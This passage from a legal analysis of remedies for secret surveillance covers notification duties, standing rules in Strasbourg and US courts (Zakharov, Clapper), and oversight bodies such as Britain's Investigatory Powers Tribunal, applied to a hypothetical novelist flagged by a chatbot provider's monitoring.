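The Justice Department changed this practice in 2013. That October, it notified Jamshid Muhtorov, a terrorism defendant it had arrested almost two years earlier. The duty to notify had been in force all along, but the department had read it narrowly, and defendants could hardly object to that reading while it kept them from knowing that it affected them.

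A defendant who gets a notice may still be unable to challenge the surveillance effectively. If the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security, the judge examines the surveillance application in private. In 2014, a federal judge in Chicago ordered the government to show such an application to defence lawyers with security clearance, but an appeals court reversed the order. The defence then had to challenge the surveillance without knowing the facts the government had used to justify it.

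### How many people get a notice

Under the US wiretap statute, prosecutors have to report roughly how many people had their communications intercepted in each case, but not how many of them received an inventory. The reports therefore don't show how often judges postpone notice, or how many unnamed callers they decide to inform.

US intelligence agencies count the criminal cases in which the government gives notice of foreign-intelligence surveillance. Around 2020, there were only a handful a year, while the agencies had more than 200,000 targets under Section 702 alone. The gap shows that a notice rule tied to court proceedings can reach only a small share of the people under surveillance. It doesn't mean that prosecutors ignored the rules, since most of those targets were foreigners abroad who would never face an American court.

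Bulgaria publishes more useful numbers. After losing its case in 2007, it set up a National Bureau to supervise the use of "special means of surveillance", which include telephone tapping. The Bureau must notify people without being asked, but only if the surveillance was unlawful. Even then, it does not notify them if doing so would defeat the purpose of the surveillance, reveal techniques or equipment, or endanger an undercover agent or the agent's family and friends.

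From 2014 to 2017, the Bureau received 354 complaints and sent 21 notices, two of them to the same person. These figures can't show what share of complaints succeeded, because the Bureau can send a notice without a complaint. They also can't show how much unlawful surveillance there was, since the Bureau may have missed some cases and kept others secret under the exceptions.

Bulgaria's rule lets the supervisor, the Bureau, decide whether surveillance was lawful, which is the question people would want to put to a court. If the Bureau wrongly decides that it was lawful, the person doesn't get a notice and can't contest the decision. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court has also held that people cannot ask a court to review the Bureau's notifications. The rule would be attractive if an independent judge first examined every case, because notices would then go to the people who most need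 a remedy.

### Replies and notices that reveal too little

Kanev also asked the Bureau whether anyone had used these special means against him. According to *Kanev*, the Bureau wrote to the five authorities that could have used them. Three answered no, and the replies of the other two were classified. The Bureau then told him that its enquiries had not indicated any unlawful use, which could mean either that nobody had monitored him or that somebody had done so lawfully.

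The Bureau has sent similarly worded replies to other people. It told one of them that there had been no unlawful surveillance, but a criminal case later showed that the authorities had monitored the suspects and broken the rules. The trial court excluded the resulting evidence. The Bureau's reply was worse than no reply, because it gave the person a reason to stop asking.

A genuine notice can also contain too little to act on. Under the Bureau's internal rules, its notices give the reference numbers of the surveillance application and the warrant, the authorities that requested and issued them, and the dates of the unlawful surveillance, but they don't have to explain what was unlawful about it. In 2021, a Sofia court dismissed a claim for damages because the Bureau's notice didn't describe the contents of the application or the warrant, which left the court with no basis for finding the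 surveillance unlawful. The claimant knew about the decision to monitor them but not the grounds for it, so only the first requirement of contestability was met.

Other Bulgarians have won between 2,000 and 27,000 leva (about €1,000 to €13,800) in court for unlawful surveillance, such as taps that continued past their time limit. In each of those cases, the Bureau had notified the claimant, and the court had information from the Bureau and sometimes the surveillance material itself. Bulgaria's highest civil court has also held that the five-year period for bringing a claim starts with the notice. Otherwise, the authorities could defeat a claim by keeping the surveillance secret for long enough.

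The American inventory doesn't give the grounds for the surveillance either, but the recipient can ask a judge to open the file. A short notice can be enough if the recipient can then ask someone with the power to disclose more. A judge can also decide how much of the file to release, which addresses part of the concern about revealing methods.

### Delays without end

Authorities can nearly always argue that an old investigation might become useful again, so a rule that requires notice only once it is safe could delay that notice for a lifetime. Reviews at fixed intervals force officials to give a current reason for not telling the person, though they don't remove this risk. In the novelist's case, officials would probably have had no such reason once they had read the chapter.

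The reviewer also needs enough information to disagree. Under the US wiretap statute, the government can ask a judge to postpone notice without the target present, so the judge hears only one side. The G 10 Commission also hears only one side. Neither can ask the novelist about the man outside the courthouse, because the question would reveal the surveillance. An independent reviewer can still ask what harm a notice would do and reject an answer that would apply to every case.

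### Bulk collection and automated screening

Notification is hardest when an agency collects communications in bulk, because it may hold messages from millions of people without knowing who most of them are. To notify them all, it would first have to identify them, which would invade their privacy more than leaving the messages unread. One way to avoid this is Germany's exception for data that officials quickly destroy without using.

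Swedish law instead requires the country's signals intelligence agency to tell people if it used search terms directly related to them, unless secrecy prevents it. This duty covered a manageable number of people, but when the European Court of Human Rights examined the system in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the agency had never notified anyone, because of secrecy.

The Luxembourg court took a more promising approach in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French anti-terrorism laws. One of these laws let the authorities make telecommunications companies run software over their customers' connection records to look for signs of a terrorist threat. The court held that the authorities must publish general information about the analysis, but don't have to notify everybody whose records the software scans. If the software finds a match and the authorities identify the person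 to look more closely, they must notify that person individually as soon as this no longer jeopardises their work.

The duty to notify someone thus begins when officials single them out, and it applies even if the closer look clears them. The ruling doesn't directly govern the novelist's case, because the French software screened connection records for the state, while a chatbot provider reads the text of conversations for its own purposes. But both follow a similar sequence, in which software scans everybody and a person then looks into a few of the matches.

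## Challenging secret monitoring without proof of being watched

A duty to notify helps only the people whom officials decide to notify. Anyone else who suspects secret monitoring can still try to sue, but courts usually turn away people who can't show that it reached them. Lawyers call the entitlement to bring a case standing, and secrecy makes it very hard to get:

1. Courts hear only people whom a measure has affected.
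2. Secret monitoring hides whom it has affected.
3. So nobody can get a court to review it, and the better a system keeps its secret, the safer it is from review.

Notification tells only some people that they were monitored, and only afterward. The European Court of Human Rights has instead relaxed the rule about who can sue. American federal courts have mostly kept that rule and largely accept that people who cannot prove they were watched may be unable to sue.

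The rule has a sensible purpose, because a court that heard everyone who disliked a law would end up settling political disputes, often with few facts. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that the European Convention on Human Rights does not allow members of the public to sue in the general interest. Applicants normally have to show that a measure directly affected them. The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and the U.S. Supreme Court treats this limit as part of the separation of powers.

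### How Europe relaxed the rule

The European Court of Human Rights heard *Klass* even though none of the five German applicants knew whether anyone had monitored them. The court held that a person may, under certain conditions, claim to be a victim just because secret measures exist or because a law permits them. Those conditions depend on the right at stake, the secrecy of the measures, and the person's connection to them.

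The five Germans qualified because the statute let officials monitor anybody's mail and telephone calls. The judges also found that the law already interfered with the rights of every user of the post and telephone, including people the authorities never monitored, because people communicate less freely when they know somebody may be listening.

After *Klass*, the Strasbourg institutions worried that anyone who feared the security services could bring a complaint, so they began to distinguish between two kinds. People who alleged that they had actually been monitored had to show a "reasonable likelihood" of it, while people who objected to the law itself could still rely on *Klass*. Governments argued for the stricter test.

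Both kinds of complaint came up in *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010). Kennedy had been tried in a high-profile murder case and campaigned against miscarriages of justice. He received hoax calls, other calls never reached him, and he believed somebody was intercepting his communications to intimidate him. The judges rejected that part of his argument because these circumstances did not make interception reasonably likely.

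The judges still let Kennedy challenge the statute. They considered the remedies available to him in Britain and the risk that the authorities had used their powers on him. They reasoned that if people can't challenge suspected surveillance at home, public suspicion of abuse is justified, and the court should look closely even when the risk to the applicant is low. Kennedy did have a remedy, since a British tribunal had already examined his complaint. But the statute allowed the authorities to intercept the communications of anybody in the country on certain grounds, and the judges could not rule out that he was at risk.

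Five years later, *Zakharov* turned this approach into a general test. Roman Zakharov was a journalist who chaired the St Petersburg branch of a group that monitored media freedom. He did not claim that anybody had tapped his telephone. Russia replied that he therefore had no case, because its law contained adequate safeguards and he had not shown a reasonable likelihood of interception. The court asked two questions:

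- **Reach.** Could the law affect the applicant, either because they belong to a group it targets or because it allows the interception of anybody's communications?
- **Remedies.** Does the country offer an effective remedy to someone who suspects surveillance? If it doesn't, applicants need not show that they were at any risk. If it does, they must show that their personal situation potentially puts them at risk.

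Zakharov passed easily. Russian law exposed every mobile phone user to interception without notice, and people who suspected it had no effective remedy.

The test removes much of the advantage of secrecy, because a state that tells people nothing and gives them nowhere to complain makes its surveillance law easier to challenge in Strasbourg. A state that wants fewer such cases therefore has a reason to provide a good domestic remedy.

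### Two applicants

Suppose the novelist lives in a country where the security services can tap any telephone and never tell anybody, and the courts reject complaints from people who can't prove a tap. Because the law applies to everyone with a telephone and the country offers no effective remedy, the novelist can challenge the law in Strasbourg without having to mention the thriller or explain why anybody would be listening.

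A biographer lives across the border under an equally broad law, but an independent tribunal there accepts complaints without proof of monitoring, reads the secret files and can order the services to delete material. Because this remedy exists, the biographer has to show a personal risk of being monitored. Telephoning retired spies for research would probably be enough, since the standard is only a potential risk and Kennedy met it with fairly little. A biographer who writes about dead composers and simply distrusts the government would probably fail.

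That second biographer may not have lost much, because the national tribunal can look in the file, which the judges in Strasbourg would not do in a challenge to the law itself. But this helps less if the tribunal sets its own threshold. According to Raible (2017), Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal decided in *Human Rights Watch v Secretary of State* that complainants must also face a potential risk of surveillance. The tribunal describes its approach as very open-minded, since it doesn't ask for the kind of arguable case that the High Court would. Even so, the composers' biographer might fail both there and in Strasbourg.

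A remedy with serious limits may not be enough to trigger the stricter requirement of showing personal risk. The European Court of Human Rights' *Surveillance measures* (2025), a summary by the court's staff, cites the Swedish case on bulk interception. In that case, the possibility that a person's messages had been intercepted and analysed could be enough to bring a challenge, without showing personal risk, because the remedies for people who suspected interception had several limitations.

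### Five Poles and three secret regimes

In 2017, the chair of the Warsaw Bar and four people who worked for or advised Warsaw NGOs complained to Poland's prime minister and the heads of its police and intelligence services. They thought their work made it highly likely that they had been monitored. The authorities replied that the services used secret measures provided for by law, and that their methods were confidential.

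The five applicants won in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024). The court found that Polish law allowed the interception of practically any telephone or internet user's data, and that people who suspected surveillance had no effective remedy. These findings meant the applicants didn't need to prove that their jobs put them at risk. The judges then examined the legislation and unanimously found three violations of Article 8.

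The first concerned wiretaps and similar operations. A judge had to authorise them, but the law did not require the judge to confirm a reasonable suspicion against the target. *Secret surveillance in Poland violates citizens’ privacy rights*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that judges approve as many as 99% of wiretap motions and blames a procedure that encourages them to rubber-stamp requests. A high approval rate could also mean that the police only ask when they have a good case. The weakness in the law matters more, because even a careful judge did not have to check for suspicion.

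The court also objected to a rule that made communications companies keep data about all their users' communications for 12 months. Police and intelligence services could access this data at any time without the company's involvement. Finally, Poland's anti-terrorism law let the head of the internal security agency put a foreigner under surveillance for three months without independent review. The agency could also monitor the communications of anyone in contact with the target, including Poles.

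The judges suggested that if surveillance did not lead to criminal proceedings, a better system might let people who were worried about it seek review by a court and, separately, by an independent body. The law also did not require people to be notified, even when notice could no longer compromise the operation.

After seven years, none of the five had learned whether anybody had monitored them. They asked for no damages because they considered the finding of a violation enough. The court ordered Poland to pay three of them about €3,155 in total for costs.

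In another 2024 case, *A.L. and E.J. v. France*, the applicants had been arrested and accused based on user data that the authorities had remotely retrieved from a closed communications network. According to the court's summary, that was enough for standing. The applicants did not have to admit to using the network, since this would have forced them to incriminate themselves. They could show how the surveillance had affected them, so they did not need the exception for secret measures.

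### The American rule

The U.S. Supreme Court had taken a stricter view before *Klass*, in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After helping to control riots in Detroit in 1967, the U.S. Army set up a system to collect information about public activities that it thought might lead to disorder. Most of the information came from news media and other publications, and some came from agents who attended public meetings. The Army stored the reports in a computer data bank in Maryland.

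The plaintiffs based their factual claims on a magazine article about the system. They argued that the system's mere existence discouraged them from exercising their right to free speech. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a subjective "chill" was not enough without a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. It had accepted claims about deterred speech before, but in those cases the government had also required or prohibited something. In one, a woman could not become a lawyer because she refused to answer a question about the organisations she had belonged to.

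The plaintiffs' own lawyer had weakened the case by telling the trial court that his clients were not "cowed and chilled" and that they represented millions of less courageous Americans. The Court answered that people can't sue over injuries to others. This makes claims about deterrence hard to bring, because the people most afraid of being watched are the least likely to put their names on a lawsuit against the Army.

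The majority also feared that federal judges would become permanent monitors of the executive, a job it thought belonged to Congress. Events gave this argument some support, since a Senate subcommittee held hearings on the system, and the Army cut it back and destroyed the data bank's records along with what the plaintiffs called a "blacklist". But Congress could act only on a system it knew about. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought the objection to standing barely deserved an answer, because the plaintiffs alleged that the Army kept files on virtually every activist political group in the country.

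The Army's system relied mostly on public information. *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) concerned private calls and emails. On the day Congress enacted Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' communications, a group of American lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued to have it declared unconstitutional. Their work involved talking to people abroad whom the government was likely to be interested in. The Court again divided five to four, and held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". In the majority's view, the plaintiffs' fear depended on five things happening:

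1. The government would decide to target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702 and not one of its other powers.
3. The special court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance would accept its procedures.
4. It would succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications.
5. Those communications would include some with the plaintiffs.

The majority called this chain speculative. The plaintiffs couldn't strengthen it because the facts they needed were secret. Even if they had proved that the government was about to intercept their calls, they would also have had to show that it would do so under Section 702.

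Someone suggested at the hearing that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. The majority rejected this because a terrorist could sue just to find out, and the judge's decision to continue or dismiss the case would reveal the answer. Any court that hears only people who were actually watched faces this problem. The Strasbourg test avoids it by letting anyone the law could reach bring a case, so hearing the case does not reveal whether the person was watched.

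The plaintiffs also argued that they were already being harmed, because they were spending money to travel for in-person conversations and avoiding some calls altogether. The majority replied that people can't "manufacture standing" by spending money to guard against a harm that may never come, since anyone could then get into court that way.

### Certain, likely or merely possible

Justice Stephen Breyer argued in his dissent that the interceptions were about as likely as most future events that common sense predicts. One plaintiff, the lawyer Scott McKay, stated that under the earlier law the government had intercepted about 10,000 telephone calls and 20,000 emails involving a client of his who was acquitted of terrorism charges. Breyer argued that the government still had the motive and the capacity to listen, and that the special court rarely blocked it. In 2011, that court received 1,676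 applications. The government withdrew two, and the court approved the rest, 30 of them with changes.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The majority examined each link in the chain, while Breyer asked whether the government would intercept at least some of the plaintiffs' communications. In a hypothetical case where each of 100 conversations has an independent 5% chance of interception, the probability that the government intercepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Real conversations aren't independent, since a single decision about whether to target a client could expose or spare all of them. But a small risk per call can still become a large risk for someone who makes many calls.

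Breyer also showed that the Court had often let people sue over harm that was not certain. It had let alfalfa farmers sue over the risk that bees would carry pollen from genetically engineered crops into their fields, partly because the farmers would have to pay for testing. He asked whether a court would turn away homeowners below a badly built dam because the risk of a flood was 60% rather than 90%. The majority conceded in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough, but found that the plaintiffs had not shown that either.

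Breyer's dissent is much closer to the majority than to *Zakharov*. He would have let McKay sue because the government was very likely to intercept McKay's calls. The novelist has no clients accused of terrorism and no foreign contacts of interest, and would probably have failed Breyer's test too. The novelist would not have had to show that interception was likely in Strasbourg if the law reached everyone and there was no remedy at home.

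### Could nobody sue?

The plaintiffs in *Clapper* warned that if they couldn't sue, the courts would never review Section 702. The majority answered that even if nobody else would have standing, that was no reason to give it to these plaintiffs. It also said the warning was wrong, because judges could review the surveillance in three other ways.

One was the special court, which has to check before the surveillance starts that the government's procedures comply with the Constitution. This is real review, but Breyer quoted the court's own description of its role under Section 702 as "narrowly circumscribed", and the people under surveillance take no part in the process.

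The majority also pointed to criminal trials, where a defendant who gets notice of Section 702 evidence can contest it. If that defendant was a lawyer's foreign client, it said, the lawyer might have a better claim to standing too. But at the time of the ruling, the Justice Department had not yet given any defendant such notice.

The last was a challenge by a communications company that the government orders to help. A company had brought such a case under an earlier law, and a review court had held that it had standing but upheld the orders. Such a company can in effect stand in for its users, because it knows about the order and they don't. Users have no equivalent when a chatbot provider monitors for abuse, because the company that would know about the monitoring is the one doing it and is unlikely to challenge it on the novelist's behalf.

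### Effects on people nobody targets

The European Court of Human Rights and the U.S. Supreme Court disagree about whether fear of surveillance counts as a harm. The European court treats the threat of surveillance as an interference with everyone's freedom to communicate, while the Supreme Court treats the fear as only a feeling. Evidence that monitoring changes people's behavior would support the European court's view.

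The plaintiffs in *Clapper* swore that they had stopped having certain conversations and spoke in generalities during others. They also said they had to travel abroad, but the majority noted that they cited only one trip, by a lawyer who went to New York to meet other lawyers.

Studies of large numbers of people don't rely on what plaintiffs say about themselves. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Views fell by nearly 30%, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked at Google searches in several countries over the same period and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

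Hardly any of these readers can have been targets, so the findings suggest that monitoring can deter people who aren't being watched. Neither study had data on why people stayed away, and some may have lost interest in terrorism as the news moved on. Wikipedia's page-view counts also don't show who stopped reading. Both studies measured the reaction to a sudden scandal, which may be stronger than the reaction to a privacy policy that few people read.

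There is less evidence about chatbots. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tran and others, which found that users' willingness to have their chats disclosed to third parties depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. That finding doesn't show whether users would type less if they knew that somebody might read their chats.

Monitoring also deters people only if they know it exists, so evidence of deterrence cannot support a challenge to a completely secret system until it leaks. Chatbot users can know they are monitored, since the large providers publicly describe their monitoring.

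### What winning can change

An abstract challenge to a surveillance law may not reveal whether the applicant was monitored. In Kennedy's case, the court agreed to examine the statute but could not tell him whether anybody had listened to his calls. In *Zakharov* and *Pietrzak*, the court likewise made findings about legislation but did not decide whether the authorities had a file on any of the applicants.

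New rules can still help people who never learn they were flagged. Suppose a court required providers to delete the text and scores whenever a reviewer dismissed a flag. The novelist's record would be deleted without a complaint. But it would remain if the rule covered only new flags, or if the reviewer had wrongly upheld the novelist's flag. Someone would have to open the file to find that mistake, and an abstract challenge doesn't give anyone a reason to open it.

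A court also can't put the new rules into practice by itself. After a Strasbourg judgment, the state has to change its law, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers supervises that process.

An abstract challenge needs evidence about how the system works in general, and Zakharov had a good deal of it. He cited published laws and official statistics showing that Russian courts approved 416,045 of 420,242 requests under the main surveillance statute in 2013. He also produced notes in which three district courts described their own practice. One had never refused a request, and none had examined a complaint from anyone under surveillance. He found a ministerial order under which the equipment could not log interceptions, so even an honest inspector would have struggled to reconstruct them.

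Someone challenging a chatbot provider's monitoring would have much less evidence, since providers publish few error rates and keep their exact referral criteria secret. A court could examine whether the published rules were too vague, but it would have to make the provider hand over its records before it could judge how often the system mistakenly flags people like the novelist.

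## Oversight bodies that can inspect secret files

The third answer in surveillance law is to have an independent body inspect the secret file on the person's behalf. The person doesn't see the file and may never learn whether there was one.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights set out how good such a body has to be. The case concerned bulk interception: British intelligence copied international internet traffic and searched it using selectors, such as email addresses. The court thought a duty to notify people might achieve little here, because the agency may not know where a target lives and a national security exception can swallow the rule. It held that a remedy open to people who have had no notice can be effective, and "may even offer better guarantees of a proper procedure". A state that relies on one must provide:

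1. A body independent of the government, which need not be a court.
2. A fair procedure, with argument from both sides as far as secrecy allows.
3. Decisions that give reasons.
4. Binding powers, including the power to stop unlawful interception and have the material destroyed.

The court called Britain's complaints tribunal a "robust judicial remedy", but Britain still lost because the tribunal could not make up for weak checks earlier in the process. A minister had approved the interception instead of an independent body, the warrant applications didn't list the types of selectors, and analysts could search for a particular person without anyone else in the agency approving it first.

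### Why the Swedish system fell short

On the same day, the court ruled on Sweden's bulk interception in *Centrum för rättvisa*. Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate looked strong on paper. Current or former judges chaired its board, and it could read all the signals intelligence agency's documents and order the agency to stop collecting data or to destroy what it had collected. It had carried out 102 inspections in eight years. Anyone in the world could ask it to check whether the agency had intercepted their messages, without explaining why they suspected it. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), a smaller panel of the court had unanimously accepted the Swedish system in 2018.

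The larger panel found two faults in how the Inspectorate handled complaints. The Inspectorate also supervised the agency's daily work and gave it access to the cables, so a complaint could require the Inspectorate to judge its own decisions. And it told complainants only that it had investigated. The judges thought this relied too much on the "initiative and perseverance of appointed officials operating away from the public eye". They would have accepted reasons that only a security-cleared lawyer could read.

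Swedes could also complain to the Chancellor of Justice, who scrutinises public officials, but the European Court of Human Rights counted only twelve such complaints in 2008 and one in 2013. By 15 votes to 2, the judges found that Sweden had violated Article 8, because the review of complaints was weak, the rules on destroying material had a gap, and the agency could send intelligence abroad without weighing the privacy of the people concerned.

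### Britain's Tribunal and Commissioner

The judges told Sweden to look at Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal for proof that secrecy and reliable review can coexist. Lord Justice Singh (2025), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, a lecture he gave after seven years as its president, described how it works. Suppose the novelist rang several gun dealers while researching the courthouse chapter and now suspects that the police are listening:

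1. The novelist sends in a complaint, which is free, and describes what happened as well as they can. They don't necessarily need evidence.
2. The Tribunal can reject the complaint as too late, outside its powers, or "frivolous or vexatious".
3. If it accepts the complaint, the police must hand over whatever documents it requires. It can also send in inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of surveillance powers, and they can arrive unannounced.
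4. It usually decides on the papers. If it holds a hearing, it tries to hold it in public but closes the doors for secret evidence.
5. If the police acted unlawfully, the Tribunal tells the novelist, normally with its findings of fact. It can award compensation, cancel a warrant or order the police to destroy records. Otherwise it writes that it has made no determination in the novelist's favour.
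6. Since the end of 2018, either side has been able to appeal on a point of law. Singh knew of only one case that had reached the Court of Appeal of England and Wales.

The inspectors matter because an agency can deny having a file. When one police force told the Tribunal that it held nothing relevant, inspectors went to its offices, interviewed staff and searched its records.

The Tribunal acts only on complaints, so it can't help a novelist who suspects nothing. The Commissioner can help such a person by inspecting files without a complaint. In 2016, the predecessor office examined 970 interception warrants, equal to 61% of those in force at the end of the year. If disclosure is in the public interest, the Commissioner must tell people about a serious error that affected them and inform them of their right to go to the Tribunal.

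Very few people receive such a notice. According to IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers*, the Commissioner's office investigated 12 possible serious errors in 2022 and found that 11 were not serious. The other went before the Tribunal. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* lists 11 more investigations, two of which led the Commissioner to decide that the people affected should be told. One involved officials seizing migrants' mobile phones, and the other involved a wrongful arrest.

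The legal test for a serious error helps explain the low numbers. The error must have caused the person significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of their human rights is not enough by itself. If the police mistakenly listened to the novelist's calls about plot structure and took no further action, they would probably not have to tell the novelist.

### How often complainants win

Complaints to the Tribunal rose from under 100 in 2001 to about 250 in 2015 and over 400 in 2023. In 2024 there were more than 800, but over 400 of those related to the Manchester Arena bombing. About a third of complaints concern the intelligence services, and the rest concern law enforcement or other public authorities, such as local councils.

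Few complainants win. In 2009, the Tribunal finished 125 cases and decided one in the complainant's favour, only the fourth such decision since it opened in 2000. The Tribunal made its first findings against the intelligence agencies after the Snowden leaks, according to The Register's *I spy a secret High Court* (2016), which covers the Tribunal's report on 2011 to 2015. Singh calls the number of successful cases in recent years relatively small but significant, without giving a figure.

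Most complaints never reach a finding. *Powers and Safeguards*, a chapter of a 2015 review by Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, reports that the Tribunal was at the time rejecting about half of them as frivolous or vexatious. Singh says the vast majority now end this way. A tribunal that demands no evidence will attract many people with unfounded fears, so few complaints would succeed even if the judges were fair. As with Anthropic's ban appeals, though, a low success rate could also mean careless reviews.

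Complainants who win can wait years and still not recover their legal costs. The journalists Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney complained about the Police Service of Northern Ireland in June 2019. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025), the police first responded on McCaffrey's case in February 2020 and were sent Birney's only in 2022. In December 2024 the Tribunal found that the police had acted unlawfully and awarded each man £4,000 in compensation. It then ruled that it had no power to make the police pay the men's legal costs, and called this gap not entirely satisfactory.

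### Germany's G 10 Commission

Germany's Commission gets involved much earlier than the British Tribunal. If an intelligence service wanted to tap the novelist's telephone:

1. The ministry would order the tap and put the order before the Commission, normally before the tap began.
2. The Commission would decide whether the tap was lawful and necessary. It does this without a complaint, but people who think they are under surveillance can also ask it to look.
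3. If the Commission objected, the ministry would have to end the tap immediately.
4. After the tap ended, the Commission would control how long the service could delay telling the novelist.

This protects people who don't suspect they are being tapped, because the Commission reviews every tap. If the service is lawfully tapping someone who complains, that person still has to wait until it is safe for the service to notify them.

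If the Commission approves a tap and the novelist later complains, the Commission has to review its own approval, a weakness that the Swedish case exposed. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the German system in *Klass*, but that was decades before it criticised Sweden's Inspectorate for combining the two roles. German law reduces the problem by letting people go to an ordinary court once they have been notified.

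The government has also withheld information from the Commission. After the Snowden leaks, it refused the Commission's request for a list of selectors that the US National Security Agency had supplied to German intelligence. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the Commission's case without deciding whether the refusal was justified, because the Commission was not entitled to bring such a case. The Commission's right to inspect files is weaker because it cannot enforce that right through such a case.

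### Indirect access to police files in the EU

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which covers how the police handle personal data, normally lets people ask what data the police hold about them. The police can refuse, for instance if an answer would endanger an investigation. The person can then ask a data protection authority to check the file, which lawyers call indirect access.

In Belgium, Gobert explains, access is only indirect, so anyone who wants to exercise these rights against the police must go through the supervisory body for police information. A man known as BA did so after the authorities refused him a security clearance he needed for work because he had taken part in demonstrations. According to De Bandt, after checking the police files, the body told him only that it had verified the lawfulness of all the processing. When he sued, the first court held that it had no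 power to hear the case.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour in November 2023. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/22* (2023), the authority's answer is a legally binding decision, so the person must be able to challenge it in court. The authority must at least tell the person that it has made the necessary checks and that they can go to court. National law must allow it to say more unless a public interest prevents this. If the authority gives only the minimum, a judge must be able to see the grounds and evidence behind the decision and weigh the need for secrecy against the person's rights.

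The ruling doesn't entitle BA to read his file, but it does allow a judge to read it and disagree with the oversight body that read it first. In the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-333/22* (2023), Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the court, had also criticised Belgium's decision to rule out direct access altogether, which she considered incompatible with EU law. If the police can refuse access only where they have a reason, most people with harmless files can see them.

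### The US Data Protection Review Court

The newest of these bodies exists because of a trade dispute about data. EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately, and the Court of Justice had twice struck down arrangements with the United States, partly because Europeans had no proper remedy against American surveillance. In October 2022, President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which created one. For a novelist living in France, it would work as follows:

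1. The novelist complains to the French data protection authority, without having to show that American intelligence holds any of their data. The complaint then goes to Washington.
2. A civil liberties officer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates and can order the agencies to put right any violation.
3. The novelist receives a standard reply. It states that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or led to an order "requiring appropriate remediation".
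4. The novelist can ask the Data Protection Review Court to look again. Three judges from outside the government examine the file, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing for the novelist's interests.
5. The judges' decision binds the agencies, and the novelist receives the same standard reply.

The reply is the same, and true, whether the agencies had never heard of the novelist or the judges had just ordered them to destroy three years of illegally collected emails. The executive order softens this slightly by requiring the US Department of Commerce to ask, at least every five years, whether the information about the review is still secret, and to tell the complainant if it is not.

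Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission decision that accepted this system. Latombe also sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

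Latombe appealed on 31 October. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists his grounds, two of which concern the Data Protection Review Court. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing its judges leave it too dependent on the government, and that it isn't a tribunal established by law because it rests on an executive order and regulation rather than a statute. The General Court had considered whether the order and regulation contained enough safeguards and thought their formal status didn't matter. He also relies on *Big Brother Watch* to argue that an independent body should have to approve bulk collection before it starts.

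The appeal goes to the Court of Justice, which JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* describes as historically more sceptical of American surveillance than the General Court. In August 2026, Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge* still listed the appeal as filed, so the system remains in force for now.

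### Answers that neither confirm nor deny

All these bodies must answer people whom an agency may be lawfully watching. If the Tribunal told everyone with an empty file that nobody was watching them, anyone who got a vaguer answer would know that somebody was. So people with empty files must also get a neither-confirm-nor-deny reply, which is unhelpful to them but keeps other people's files secret.

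In 1979, British Home Office officials planned for advisers who could assure a complainant that if there had been a tap, there had been good reason for it, according to Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*, by the legal scholar Bernard Keenan. The resulting tribunal, Britain's first for such complaints, was set up in 1985 and never upheld one. In 2003, its successor, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, began to separate questions of law from questions of fact. It can assume in public that a complainant's allegations are true, decide whether such surveillance would be lawful, and then check in private what happened. This lets people learn what the rules are even if they get no answer about their own case.

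The British and American replies give complainants different amounts of information. In an invented example, 100 people complain, of whom 90 were never monitored, 8 were monitored lawfully and 2 were monitored unlawfully. The reviewers accept every complaint for review and make no mistakes.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people never monitored | No determination | Standard reply |
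| 8 people monitored lawfully | No determination | Standard reply |
| 2 people monitored unlawfully | Finding in their favour | Standard reply |

In Britain, 98 people get the same letter, and 8 of them were monitored. Their chance of having been monitored drops only from 10% to about 8%, so a criminal under a lawful tap learns almost nothing. The two people with valid complaints are told and can ask for compensation. In the United States nobody is told anything, so the two victims have to trust that the judges found the violation and that the agencies corrected it.

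The American rule withholds the result from every victim of unlawful monitoring to guard against the few who might misuse it. The precaution has some justification, because a person whom an agency monitored unlawfully may still be dangerous. The agency may have had good grounds but let the paperwork lapse. The British Tribunal can withhold its reasons or findings in such a case, because its duty to inform the complainant is subject to national security.

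A review can be useful even if the reply is uninformative. If the reviewers order an agency to delete the novelist's file, the file is gone whether or not the novelist knows. But the novelist can't tell if the review was a bad one. The Bulgarian bureau wrongly told a person that there had been no unlawful surveillance, and the error came out only because of a criminal trial.

### Lawyers for an absent party

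A judge who hears only from the agency may not notice what is missing from its account. Many countries therefore use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person who can't see it. Britain introduced them in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. Once they have read the secret material, they usually need permission to speak to the person they represent, in case they reveal some of it.

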